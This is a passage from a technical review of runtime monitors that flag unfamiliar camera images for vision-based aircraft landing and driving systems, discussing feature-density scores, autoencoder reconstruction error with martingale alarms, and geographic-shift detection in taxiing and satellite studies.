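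The study also judges the box around the runway, not the position that the aircraft needs, and it treats images one at a time. A real approach produces thousands of images in succession, so the share of single images rejected does not give the share of landings interrupted. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use. With all three running, the system would discard 31% of all images even though the detector had found the runway correctly, and it would still be wrong on more than one in six of the images it kept.

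## Feature density with pretrained image encoders: the driving experiments of Keser and colleagues

Dario and colleagues found that brightness, saturation, entropy and edges were almost no help in predicting which images of new runways their detector would get wrong. A desert airport and a coastal one can easily have similar averages for all four. A pretrained encoder, which is a neural network trained on a very wide range of pictures, captures far more detail about an image, and several are free to download. It turns an image into an embedding of several hundred numbers, and images with similar content usually get similar embeddings.

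*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these embeddings reveal that a street scene differs from the training images of a car's vision network. The encoder is separate from the car's network, so the same monitor could run beside any runway detector. Dario and colleagues' scheme would class it as an OOD monitor, whereas their own box check is an OMS monitor.

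### Measuring how far an image falls from the training data

Engineers pass every training image through the encoder and store the embeddings. They then fit a density model, a formula whose value is higher where the embeddings are more crowded. In flight, the software would encode each new image, calculate the density at that point and reject the image if the density was too low. The encoder's weights never change, and the engineers need no labels.

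The simplest density model is a single bell-shaped cloud, or Gaussian, with the mean *μ* and covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings. It leads to the Mahalanobis distance, which Torens and colleagues applied to their four image statistics. For a new embedding *f*,

*d*² = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*).

This is the distance from the average training image, measured in each direction in units of the spread in that direction.

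The *k*-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the cloud's shape. It is the length of *f* − *f*₍ₖ₎, where *f*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training embedding. The software has to store all the training embeddings on board and search them.

A Gaussian mixture uses several clouds. Cloud *j* has its own mean *μ*ⱼ, covariance Σⱼ and weight *π*ⱼ, the weights add up to 1, and the score is

log *p*(*f*) = log Σⱼ *π*ⱼ N(*f*; *μ*ⱼ, Σⱼ),

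where the first Σ is a sum over the clouds and N is the Gaussian density. With only one cloud, this equals a constant minus *d*²/2, so it ranks images exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does.

A normalizing flow is a neural network *g* that learns to move the training embeddings into one standard Gaussian cloud, and whose steps can all be reversed. Its score is

log *p*(*f*) = log N(*g*(*f*); 0, I) + log |det J(*f*)|,

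where J contains the derivatives of *g*. The second term corrects for stretching and squeezing. If *g* squeezes a region to half its volume, the true density there is half the density in the standard cloud. In the flow that Keser and colleagues used, each step leaves half of the numbers, *x*₁, unchanged and replaces the other half with *x*₂ · exp(*s*(*x*₁)) + *t*(*x*₁), where *s* and *t* are small networks. Suppose the embeddings lie along the curve *x*₂ = *x*₁². A step with *s* = 0 and *t* = −*x*₁² straightens the curve into a line, which a single Gaussian fits much better.

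As an invented two-dimensional example, suppose that four training images of airport A have the embeddings (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (3, 3), and four of airport B have (9, 1), (9, 3), (11, 1) and (11, 3). The overall mean is (6, 2), the variances are 17 and 1, and the two coordinates do not vary together, so *d*² = (*x* − 6)²/17 + (*y* − 2)². The mixture has one cloud per airport, centred on (2, 2) and (10, 2), each with weight ½ and a variance of 1 in both directions.

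| New image | Embedding | Mahalanobis distance, one cloud | Distance to second-nearest training image | Log density, two clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport A again | (2.5, 2) | 0.85 | 1.12 | −2.66 |
| New airport C | (6, 2) | 0 | 3.16 | −9.84 |
| New airport D | (2, 6) | 4.12 | 3.16 | −10.53 |

All three scores flag airport D as unfamiliar. But the single cloud gives airport C the highest possible familiarity, because C lies exactly at the average of A and B, where there are no training images. The mixture gives C a very low density because it is four standard deviations from both centres.

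### Nineteen encoders and five scores

Keser and colleagues compared 19 versions of four encoders. CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with captions. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learned from images without labels. Grounding DINO detects objects described in words, and the researchers used only its image encoder.

They computed five scores from each encoder's embeddings. Two use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. One of these averages the similarity to every training image, and the other takes the similarity to the average training embedding. The third score comes from a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the training data. The other two come from the Gaussian mixture and the flow. They chose the number of Gaussians in the mixture with the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a better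 fit against the extra parameters. They report no Mahalanobis score, and only a rival method uses nearest neighbours.

Most of the tests use Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from German cities. Its training images define what is familiar, and the monitor should accept its validation images and reject images from other datasets or altered versions of Cityscapes. The tests on real bad weather use ACDC, a dataset that pairs each image taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness with a clear-weather image of the same spot. In these tests, the clear images define what is familiar.

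The main measure is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which Xia and Bouganis also used. The table gives the miss rate in percent for one version of each encoder paired with the flow.

| Kind of shift | Images to reject | CLIP (RN50x64) | DINO (ViT-B/8) | DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | Grounding DINO (SwinB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Light artificial fog | 67 | 52 | 83 | 36 |
| Covariate | Heavy artificial fog | 21 | 9 | 54 | 0 |
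| Covariate | Artificial lens flare | 47 | 33 | 80 | 5 |
| Covariate | Artificial rain on the lens | 4 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Covariate | Real fog | 4 | 35 | 46 | 8 |
| Covariate | Real night | 23 | 27 | 31 | 2 |
| Covariate | Real rain | 22 | 58 | 58 | 35 |
| Covariate | Real snow | 3 | 34 | 28 | 4 |
| Semantic | Real small obstacles on the road | 37 | 59 | 46 | 16 |
| Semantic | Artificial objects added to Cityscapes | 43 | 65 | 69 | 2 |
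| Both | Obstacles in varied surroundings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | Indian roads | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

On covariate shift, Grounding DINO with the flow did best overall and caught nearly everything except light fog and real rain. The rain images mostly show wet roads after a shower, with no drops on the lens. Keser and colleagues suggest that the encoders react more to disturbances at the camera than to changes in the scene. That fits Grounding DINO but not CLIP, which missed many images with artificial fog or flare and very few with real fog or snow. If Keser and colleagues are right about Grounding DINO, it would be less suited to detecting unfamiliar airports, because a new airport changes the scene without disturbing the camera.

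On semantic shift, the result depended heavily on the density model. With Grounding DINO embeddings, the average similarity to the training images missed 83% of the artificial objects, the mixture missed 58% and the flow missed 2%. The embedding clearly contained the information needed to detect the objects, but the similarity score did not use it. The 2% may understate the flow's miss rate, because an image generator added the objects to the images and the flow may have responded partly to traces of the generator. On real obstacles, the flow missed 16%.

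When new objects and new conditions appeared together, most encoders had a miss rate of zero. Keser and colleagues expected this, since two changes move an image further from the training data than one does.

The best figures may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested 95 combinations of 19 encoders and five scores and identified the best one on the same images they used to report its results. Its lead is large and fairly consistent across datasets, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

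### How much the encoder contributes

Keser and colleagues also ran seven established OOD methods on a network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel, and fitted their own density models to features from encoders trained only on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for some of these methods.

| Method | Real obstacles | Artificial objects | Heavy artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
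| Nearest neighbours, pixel-labelling network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, pixel-labelling network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 from CLIP, mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SwinB trained on ImageNet, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SwinB from Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

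The nearest-neighbour method did no better than chance on some sets, and in artificial rain it rated the altered images as more familiar than the originals. Keser and colleagues partly attribute this to unreliable similarity measures, but their average similarity score reached 0.94 on the real obstacles with the largest CLIP encoder. The features are the more likely cause, since training a network to label the pixels of German streets does little to make it represent anything else. Keser and colleagues did not test nearest neighbours on a pretrained encoder, so the table is not evidence against that combination.

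The advantage of the newer encoders is also less general than the paper's conclusion suggests. With the same ResNet-50 design and the same mixture, CLIP training did better than ImageNet training on new objects but worse in fog and rain. GradNorm, which measures how strongly an image would change the network's weights, nearly matched the best density score in fog and rain. It needs no extra encoder, so an engineer concerned only with weather could reasonably choose it. The argument for the larger encoders depends on their results under changes in content, and an unfamiliar airport is partly such a change.

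### None of the tests changed only the city or country

The Indian images come closest to a geographic shift, but they also differ in vehicles, road users and weather, and probably in camera. The monitor detected this combination of changes with a miss rate of zero, but it might not detect a change of country alone.

The DINOv2 results are weak evidence that place may matter. DINOv2 was the weakest of the four encoders on most weather tests, but it rejected all the Indian images. Something other than weather must have set those images apart, whether the streets, the traffic or the camera. If it was the streets, the encoder that does best on fog may not be the best choice for detecting new places. However, DINOv2's training data includes Cityscapes, which may have affected how it represents the familiar images.

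Cityscapes keeps all the images of a city in the same part of the dataset, so its validation images show German cities that are not in the training images. The test still treats these images as familiar, and the researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of them. A monitor that reacted strongly to every new German city would therefore have needed a looser threshold and would have scored worse on everything else. Daedalean's test similarly counted unseen runways among the images to accept.

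This choice is sensible for a car, which should not stop whenever it enters a new town. But it leaves unclear how much a new city raises the novelty score. Like the experiment of Dario and colleagues, this one had no new images of the training places for comparison.

Other driving research also mixes place and weather. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) tests methods for detecting shifts in a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles. Its test data include two cities (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv) and weather (rain, sleet and snow) that were all missing from training.

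ACDC pairs images of the same place in different weather. A cleaner test for geographic shift would reverse this design by pairing images of different places in the same weather. Satellite collections and simulated landing approaches make this easier than street photography does, because they usually record where each image was taken.

### Low density and wrong answers

Guérin and colleagues argue that whether an image is unfamiliar matters less than whether the network gets it wrong. Keser and colleagues tested the link between unfamiliarity and error with three pixel-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes and applied to the Indian roads. They ranked the Indian images by density, using Grounding DINO and the flow, and kept only the top 75%, 50% or 25%. They scored the networks by intersection over union, averaged over object types.

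| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Top 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Top 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Top 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Discarding images at random would leave these scores roughly unchanged, so density carries some information about errors. It did better than the image-statistics check did on new runways. But discarding three quarters of the images by density raised the scores by only four to six points, and part of that gain may come from keeping simpler scenes.

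At the threshold behind the miss rates above, the monitor rejects essentially every Indian image, including those the networks handle fairly well. To sort better images from worse ones, the researchers had to ignore that threshold and rank the Indian images against one another. A landing system would face the same choice at a new airport. The strict threshold would make it refuse the whole approach, while setting a looser one would require knowing in advance how error rates rise as density falls. That relationship would have to hold from one airport to the next, which the experiment did not test because it covered one new country as a single group.

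### Runways and taxiing

A limited search of preprints found no test of a feature-density score on held-out runways. Dario and colleagues had suitable images of 79 new runways but did not include such a score among their monitors. Valentin and colleagues' monitor also uses embeddings, but with a trained classifier instead of a density score.

The nearest relative comes from taxiing. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) describes a monitor based on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers *z* and to rebuild the image from them. Training pushes the values of *z* towards a standard Gaussian cloud, so the density is easy to calculate. The monitor's confidence is

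conf(*z*) = (Πᵢ exp(−*z*ᵢ²/2))^(1/*κ*),

where *κ* adjusts the scale. With two numbers and *κ* = 2, an image at (0, 0) gets a confidence of 1 and an image at (2, 2) gets about 0.14. The researchers added this monitor to a prototype of an automatic taxiing system, where it ran in real time at a moderate computing cost and could flag unusual inputs. They present this as a check of feasibility, without figures for how often the monitor was right, and it says nothing about new airports.

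The formula shares a weakness with other density scores. With 100 numbers, the squares of *z* for an ordinary image add up to about 100, so hardly any training image lies near zero. Yet an image that compresses to all zeros would get full confidence. A monitor should arguably also treat an image as suspicious if it lies much too close to zero.

Two other taxiing studies use different alarms. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) trains a classifier to recognise images after which the simulated aircraft would leave the runway.

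### What the method would need for airports

Engineers would first have to decide what to encode. The runway detector works on the whole image and the corner network on a crop, and they can fail for different reasons. A road that looks like a runway may mislead the detector, while an odd surface or faded markings may mislead the corner network. This suggests computing two scores, one for the whole image and one for the crop.

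Neither input is ideal on its own. The approach range in LARD runs from 3 nautical miles (about 5,600 metres) down to 0.08 (about 150 metres). Over that range, a 45-metre-wide runway grows from about 7 pixels across to about 270 in a LARD 2.0 image. If the software shrinks the image to 224 pixels before encoding it, the distant runway is less than 2 pixels wide, and the embedding describes almost only the surroundings. A crop removes the surroundings, but it exists only if the detector has found something. Enlarging a distant runway to fill the crop also blurs it, so the embedding would partly reflect distance.

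Distance could hide a new airport in another way. Suppose one number in the embedding rises steadily from 0 to 10 during an approach, with a standard deviation of 1 around its expected value at each distance. Over the whole approach, its standard deviation is about 3.1. Halfway along the approach at a new airport, the number is 8 instead of 5. This looks ordinary among all the training images, because it is only about one standard deviation from their average, but it is three standard deviations from the average for training images at the same distance. The aircraft usually has a satellite position, so the software could compare each image only with training images from a similar distance. This would fail if the satellite position was wrong, which is one of the cases when a pilot would most want a camera-based system.

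Light needs the same treatment. Keser and colleagues' best monitor flagged 98% of the night images, although they showed the same places as the daytime images. A density model trained on airports at noon might therefore give a familiar airport at dusk a higher novelty score than a new airport at noon. LARD includes an estimated time of day for each image, so researchers could match test images by hour.

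The number of clouds is harder to choose. With one cloud for all the airports, an unusual airport can fall in an empty region between familiar ones, as airport C did in the example. With a separate cloud for each airport, the clouds would be tight because images of the same runway are so alike, and nearly every new airport would fall outside them. The monitor would then do little more than check whether an airport was in the training set, which can be done from the flight plan without a monitor.

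Separate clouds also need more data than is available. The training set of Dario and colleagues has about 290 images per runway. The Mahalanobis formula needs the inverse of the covariance matrix, and for Grounding DINO's 768-number embeddings that inverse does not exist with fewer than 769 images. Engineers could instead give each airport its own mean and estimate one shared covariance from all the images. This assumes that images vary in much the same way at every airport, which is plausible because every approach changes the distance and angle in a similar way.

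Even then, the model would estimate how images vary at one airport much better than how airports differ, because the sample size for differences between airports is the number of airports. Twenty-two runways provide 22 centres in a 768-dimensional space, however many images each one contributes. The 130 or so training airports in LARD 2.0 would be a considerable improvement, though still few.

The researchers could make the most of the 130 airports by leaving out one at a time. They would fit the density model to 129 airports, score the images of the remaining one, and repeat this for each airport. Bougacha and colleagues already leave out one image source at a time when they train detectors. The engineers could use the 130 results to see how novel an ordinary new airport looks, and set the threshold to reject only airports more novel than nearly all of these. That seems the right aim for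 a landing system whose detector works at most new airports.

All the images in an approach come from one airport, so the monitor could average its score over many of them. Averaging would smooth out chance differences between images and keep whatever they share, including the place. It would also reduce the computing power needed. The Grounding DINO encoder in the table processed about 16 images a second, and the smallest CLIP encoder about 64, on a data-centre graphics processor that few aircraft could carry. Keser and colleagues suggest using only every *n*th image, and a monitor that judges the airport could skip many images.

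Engineers could score an airport before the first flight there by rendering the approach from satellite maps, as in the LARD dataset. A high novelty score would lead to a test flight or more training data instead of an alarm during the descent. The rendered images would have to resemble real camera images closely enough for their scores to be comparable, and the method would miss any resurfacing of the runway done after the satellite picture was taken.

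## Reconstruction error: the autoencoder monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos

The feature-density monitors of Keser and colleagues need a pretrained encoder and a formula for density. An autoencoder gives a novelty score without either. It compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the code, and rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on the same kind of images as the vision network. The monitor then measures the reconstruction error, which is the difference between each new image and its rebuilt copy. A large error counts as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

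Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, added statistics that turn reconstruction error into an alarm. They worked at Vanderbilt University with simulated cars and networks that are small by current standards, but their design is still worth studying because it combines evidence from many images, as a landing system would have to.

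### Why a poor copy suggests an unfamiliar image

A short code cannot describe every possible image, so the network has to learn regularities in the training images. Suppose each image has two pixels, which are equally bright in every training image, as in (2, 2) or (5, 5). One number, the average brightness, is then enough to describe each training image. The network rebuilds (5, 5) exactly, but it turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). The mean squared error of that copy is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and the monitor would use this error to detect that (3, 1) breaks the pattern.

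The idea is older than the Vanderbilt work. The survey *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls reconstruction error a common novelty score and mentions that Richter and Roy used it in a collision-avoidance system.

The example also contains the method's main weakness. The network rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, although no training image was anywhere near as bright.

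### From reconstruction error to an alarm

Cai and Koutsoukos used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the code, so one image corresponds to a range of codes. The monitor draws *N* codes from this range, and the decoder produces *N* slightly different copies of the image. Each copy has its own squared error.

The monitor judges whether an error is large by comparing it with the errors on a calibration set of familiar images that the autoencoder was not trained on. The p-value of a copy is the share of calibration images with an error at least as large, so 41 such images out of 2,040 would give a p-value of about 0.02. As with the conformal margins around runway boxes, this requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If a new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its p-value is about equally likely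 to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Rejecting every image with a p-value below 0.01 would produce a false alarm every few seconds, as a 1% false-alarm rate would for the geometric check on the runway's corners. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combined the p-values of the *N* copies in a martingale, a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by *ε p*^(*ε*−1) for each p-value, where *ε* is between 0 and 1. With *ε* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the martingale by 5, and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. If all p-values are equally likely, the factor is 1 on average. The martingale grows large only if small p-values turn up too often.

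To avoid choosing *ε*, they averaged over all its values:

*M* = ∫₀¹ Πₖ *ε p*ₖ^(*ε*−1) d*ε*.

If the p-values are independent and the images are familiar, the chance that the capital ever reaches *C* is at most 1/*C*. This theorem, known as Doob's inequality, makes martingales attractive for monitoring because the bound holds however long the monitor runs.

The product runs over the copies of a single frame. A separate running total *S* carries the evidence from one frame to the next. After each frame, the monitor adds ln *M* to *S*, subtracts a constant *δ*, and resets *S* to zero if it has become negative. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *τ*. (The printed formula adds each value one frame later.)

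In this invented sequence, *N* = 3, *δ* = 1 and *τ* = 6.

| Frame | Scene | Three p-values | ln *M* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary road | 0.60, 0.30, 0.80 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | Unusual traffic sign | 0.04, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Ordinary road | 0.50, 0.90, 0.40 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Heavy rain | 0.02, 0.01, 0.05 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | Heavy rain | 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Heavy rain | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | 4.1 | 8.5 |

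The sign alone does not cause an alarm, and *S* is back at zero one frame later, but three rainy frames in a row do cause one.

If an error is larger than all the calibration errors, the formula gives a p-value of 0 and *M* is infinite. The usual fix is to count the new image as one of the calibration images. With 2,040 calibration images plus the new one, the p-value cannot fall below 1/2,041.

A more serious problem is that the theorem does not apply to the copies. Cai and Koutsoukos treat the *N* p-values as independent, but all the copies come from the same frame. If the autoencoder rebuilds that frame slightly badly, it probably does so in every copy. About one familiar frame in 20 has an error among the highest 5%. If all ten of its copies have a p-value of 0.05, *M* is about 2,100. By the theorem, *M* should be that large less than once in 2,000 frames. The constants *δ* and *τ* have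 to compensate for this, and engineers can only find suitable values by experiment. The guarantee therefore covers the p-value of a single frame but not the alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos built a second version without reconstruction, called deep support vector data description. It trains a network to map familiar images close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. This network gives only one score per image, so the martingale runs over a sliding window of the last *N* frames. They acknowledge that successive frames are not independent, but argue that treating them as independent is an acceptable approximation over a short window, when little but noise changes between frames.

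### Rain and painted lines in a driving simulator

The main experiment used an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car about 100 metres ahead, and a network estimates the distance from camera images. Cai and Koutsoukos trained this network and the autoencoder on the same 8,160 images, with the simulator's rain setting between 0 and 20 on a scale of 100. In testing, they counted images with a setting above 20 as unfamiliar. The rain was only a visual effect and did not make the road slippery.

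Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes, 92 of which included rain above the limit. In one of those 92, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres, and the car crashed into the one ahead. The average error on ordinary images was about half a metre. The table gives results for four settings of the monitors.

| Score | *N* | False alarms (of 108) | Misses (of 92) | Average delay | Computing time per image |
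|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s | 37 ms |
| Reconstruction error | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| Distance from fixed point | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| Distance from fixed point | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

These are very good results. The rain increased by only 0.1 to 0.5 points per frame, so after the average delay of about 18 frames it was 2 to 9 points above the limit. The monitor evidently reacts to small changes in weather. But Cai and Koutsoukos chose *δ* and *τ* by searching for settings with a short delay, apparently on the same 200 episodes, so the monitor would probably make some errors on new ones.

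The autoencoder monitor was also too slow with 20 copies. It needs 75 milliseconds, but a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless conclude that the computing times are much smaller than the interval between images. The distance score was faster and at least as accurate, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer reconstruction.

In one episode under familiar conditions, *S* rose after about five seconds because the autoencoder could not accurately rebuild a speed limit sign, which had nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead. At an unfamiliar airport, a building or a parked aircraft could raise the score in the same way without affecting the runway estimate.

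In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a network that steers a car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and by that standard at least some of the other 36 alarms were false. Cai and Koutsoukos accept that an unfamiliar input does not necessarily lead to a large error, and they leave open how to tell which unfamiliar inputs do. They give no false-alarm rate for roads without painted lines.

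Neither experiment moved the car to a new place. The results belong with the other evidence on covariate shift.

### Unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild

Research on simpler images has confirmed the weakness in the two-pixel example. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained each autoencoder on images of a single handwritten digit and tested whether it could reject the other nine. The autoencoder trained on zeros rebuilt some other digits better than it rebuilt about half of the test zeros, so any error threshold that rejected those digits would also reject about half of the zeros.

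Their explanation is that these images fit the pattern the code can express but have codes far from those of any training image. In the two-pixel example, the copy of (100, 100) is perfect, but its code is 100, while the training codes are between 2 and 5. They therefore added the Mahalanobis distance between the image's code and the average training code to the reconstruction error, after scaling the two to comparable sizes. With the best code length for reconstruction error alone, the combined score had a higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It was lower for 1, where both scores were nearly perfect, and for 5, where it fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

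The length of the code mattered more than these averages suggest. The table shows the AUROC for autoencoders trained on the digit 2.

| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 798 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

A longer code lets the network copy nearly any image, including those it should reject. The added distance makes up for this up to a point, but it no longer helps when the code has 798 numbers.

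Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a more general account. They prove that a linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, rebuilds some images perfectly at any distance from the training data. Most practical networks are not linear, but their units usually either output zero or pass their input through. As inputs move past the edge of the training data in one direction, the set of active units can stop changing. The network then behaves like a linear one in that direction, and its error can stay low.

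To see whether this happens with images, they trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and searched its codes for places with a low error. One code produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 also had a low-error region between the two groups of codes, where the decoder produced a mixture of both digits. The distance from the average code would probably not reveal this region, just as a single cloud gave the invented airport C a perfect score for familiarity.

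Bouman and Heskes constructed the images by searching for failures, so their results don't show that a real airport would fall on a weak spot. The weak spots also appeared or disappeared depending on the random starting weights, and sometimes from one round of training to the next. Bouman and Heskes regard this as a reason for more concern, because an autoencoder may appear to work well and engineers cannot tell from familiar data alone whether it will fail later. They recommend searching every trained autoencoder for such images before relying on it.

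Models that estimate how likely an image is can fail in the same way as the taxiing monitor's confidence formula, which would give high confidence to an image that compresses to all zeros. Suppose a very crude model treats each pixel as an independent draw from a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Pixels in an ordinary training image are typically one standard deviation from the mean, which lowers the log density by ½ per pixel. A uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5 has no such reduction, so if the images have 10,000 pixels, its density is *e*^5000 times that of an ordinary training image. An image of an airport surrounded by even, pale sand could get a high density for the same reason.

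Real generative models are much better than this, but they also fail. Bouman and Heskes cite a 2019 paper in which Nalisnick and colleagues found that variational autoencoders entirely failed to detect some OOD images. They also cite Havtorn and colleagues, who suggested in 2021 that these models learn low-level features that familiar and unfamiliar images share. Edges and textures are such features, and nearly all airports have them.

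### What this means for an unfamiliar airport

An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct grass, asphalt and straight edges may reconstruct a new airport quite well, since a new airport is largely a new arrangement of the same things. By a rough calculation, the runway itself contributes very little to the error. At six kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide and three kilometres long covers only about 90 of the million or so pixels in a *LARD 2.0* image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the autoencoder replaces the runway with grass, with an error of 0.4 at each of those pixels, the mean squared error rises by about 0.000014. Faint sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 raises it by about 0.0025, nearly 200 times as much, because the autoencoder's short code cannot reproduce random noise.

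Reconstruction error should therefore be very sensitive to noise but hardly change when the runway is far away. The effect of fog is harder to predict. Fog removes detail, and a smoother image can be easier to rebuild, so the error might even fall. The monitor of Cai and Koutsoukos flags only errors that are too large, so it would not detect a fall.

The surroundings fill most of the image, and how well the autoencoder rebuilds them depends on the length of its code. If the code is short, it may rebuild any new layout badly and raise alarms at airports that the runway detector handles well, but if the code is long, it may copy everything. The Vanderbilt autoencoder had a code of 1,024 numbers and still failed on a traffic sign. No experiment with landing images shows what code length would avoid both problems.

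Engineers could make the reconstruction depend on the information the vision network has extracted. *Trust Your Generator* (2024) describes a monitor that does this by rebuilding the image from the network's internal features. A separate classifier receives the original, the copy and the features, and predicts whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong. For a landing system, a copy in which the runway is missing or bent would be a useful warning. However, the classifier has to learn from examples of failure. The preprint used small photographs, with failures from other datasets, blur, rotation, noise and deliberate attacks. A landing system would need failures at many different airports.

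### Tests on runway images

A brief search found one reconstruction monitor tested on runway images, and none tested on landing approaches or at a held-out airport. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, an aircraft taxis along a runway in the simulator X-Plane while a network estimates its heading and distance from the centre line. Rohan Sinha and colleagues at Stanford trained the network, along with a small autoencoder with a 64-number code, on 40,000 images from clear mornings. They tested it in darkness, blur, noise, rain and snow.

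Their calibration differs from that of Cai and Koutsoukos, who compare each new error with the errors on familiar images. They instead recorded 100 taxiing runs and noted the reconstruction error at the moment in each when the network first went wrong (by more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position). They then set the threshold low enough that nearly all of these reconstruction errors would have exceeded it. This limits the share of failures that the monitor misses, whereas calibration on familiar images limits false alarms. It also uses only one value per run, so the similarity of successive frames does not undermine the calibration.

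On 900 further runs, the monitor's miss rate stayed within its limit. With the limit at 5%, the monitor raised almost no false alarms. Reconstruction error evidently predicted this network's failures in bad weather well.

Limiting the miss rate to 5% requires at least 20 failed runs, and limiting it to one in 100,000 would require about 100,000. The limit also holds only if the new runs resemble the recorded ones. Sinha and colleagues mention that engineers could make some calibration runs first when a system trained on American runways is deployed in Europe, but they did not test this. Their simulations varied the type of weather, its severity and its starting time, but not the airport.

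*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a related Stanford project, did change the airport, though without an autoencoder. It used the same simulator and added 200 taxiing sequences at New York's Kennedy airport, which was not in the training data. The monitor trains a classifier to tell new samples from old ones, which does no better than chance if nothing has changed. Each correct answer multiplies a martingale by about 1.46 and each wrong one by about 0.54, so the factor averages 1 when the classifier is at chance. An alarm sounds when the martingale reaches 100, which limits the false-alarm rate to 1%.

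They ran one such monitor on the images to detect a degraded camera and another on the network's outputs to detect a new environment. A wider or narrower runway changes the usual distances from the centre line, but they expected noise to change only the images. They repeated each test 100 times and compared the classifier with an older method that builds its martingale from conformal p-values.

| Change | Classifier: samples before alarm | Conformal p-values: samples before alarm |
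|---|---|---|
| Noise in the images | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

Both methods identified the right kind of change every time and raised no alarm when nothing had changed. Even a perfect classifier needs 13 samples to reach the alarm threshold of 100, so the alarm for noise came almost as early as possible. The alarm for the new airport took longer, and its delay corresponds to a classifier that is right roughly five times out of six.

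This is direct evidence that a monitor can detect an unfamiliar airport, but it comes from a single airport. The monitor relied on the network's outputs, so a different taxiing pattern at a familiar airport might have the same effect. Each sample appears to be a whole taxiing run, in which case the aircraft would have taxied at Kennedy about 22 times before the alarm. That is soon enough for engineers to collect new training data, but far too late for a pilot on a first approach.

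## Satellite images: detecting a new place rather than new weather or a new sensor

Hindy and colleagues tried their monitor at only one new airport. Researchers in Earth observation, the analysis of satellite images, have studied how networks handle new places far more often, because they usually train a network on regions with good maps and run it on regions without them. The satellite and the task can stay the same while the place changes, so this field offers the closest evidence on geographic shift.

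### Recognising a new region from a network's activations

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, present a detector called TARDIS. It works beside a network that engineers have already trained for another task, such as labelling land use, and leaves that network unchanged. It needs one set of images like the training data and a second set of "wild" images, which come from the places where engineers plan to use the network and may or may not resemble the training data. Engineers build the detector in four steps:

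1. They run both sets through the network and record its activations, the values that one of its layers computes. They keep only the largest value in each channel of the layer, so each image becomes a list of numbers.
2. They pool the two sets and sort the lists into clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists together.
3. If familiar images make up at least a share *T* of a cluster, they label the whole cluster familiar. Otherwise they label it unfamiliar.
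4. They train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict these labels from the lists. In use, it gives each new image a probability of being unfamiliar.

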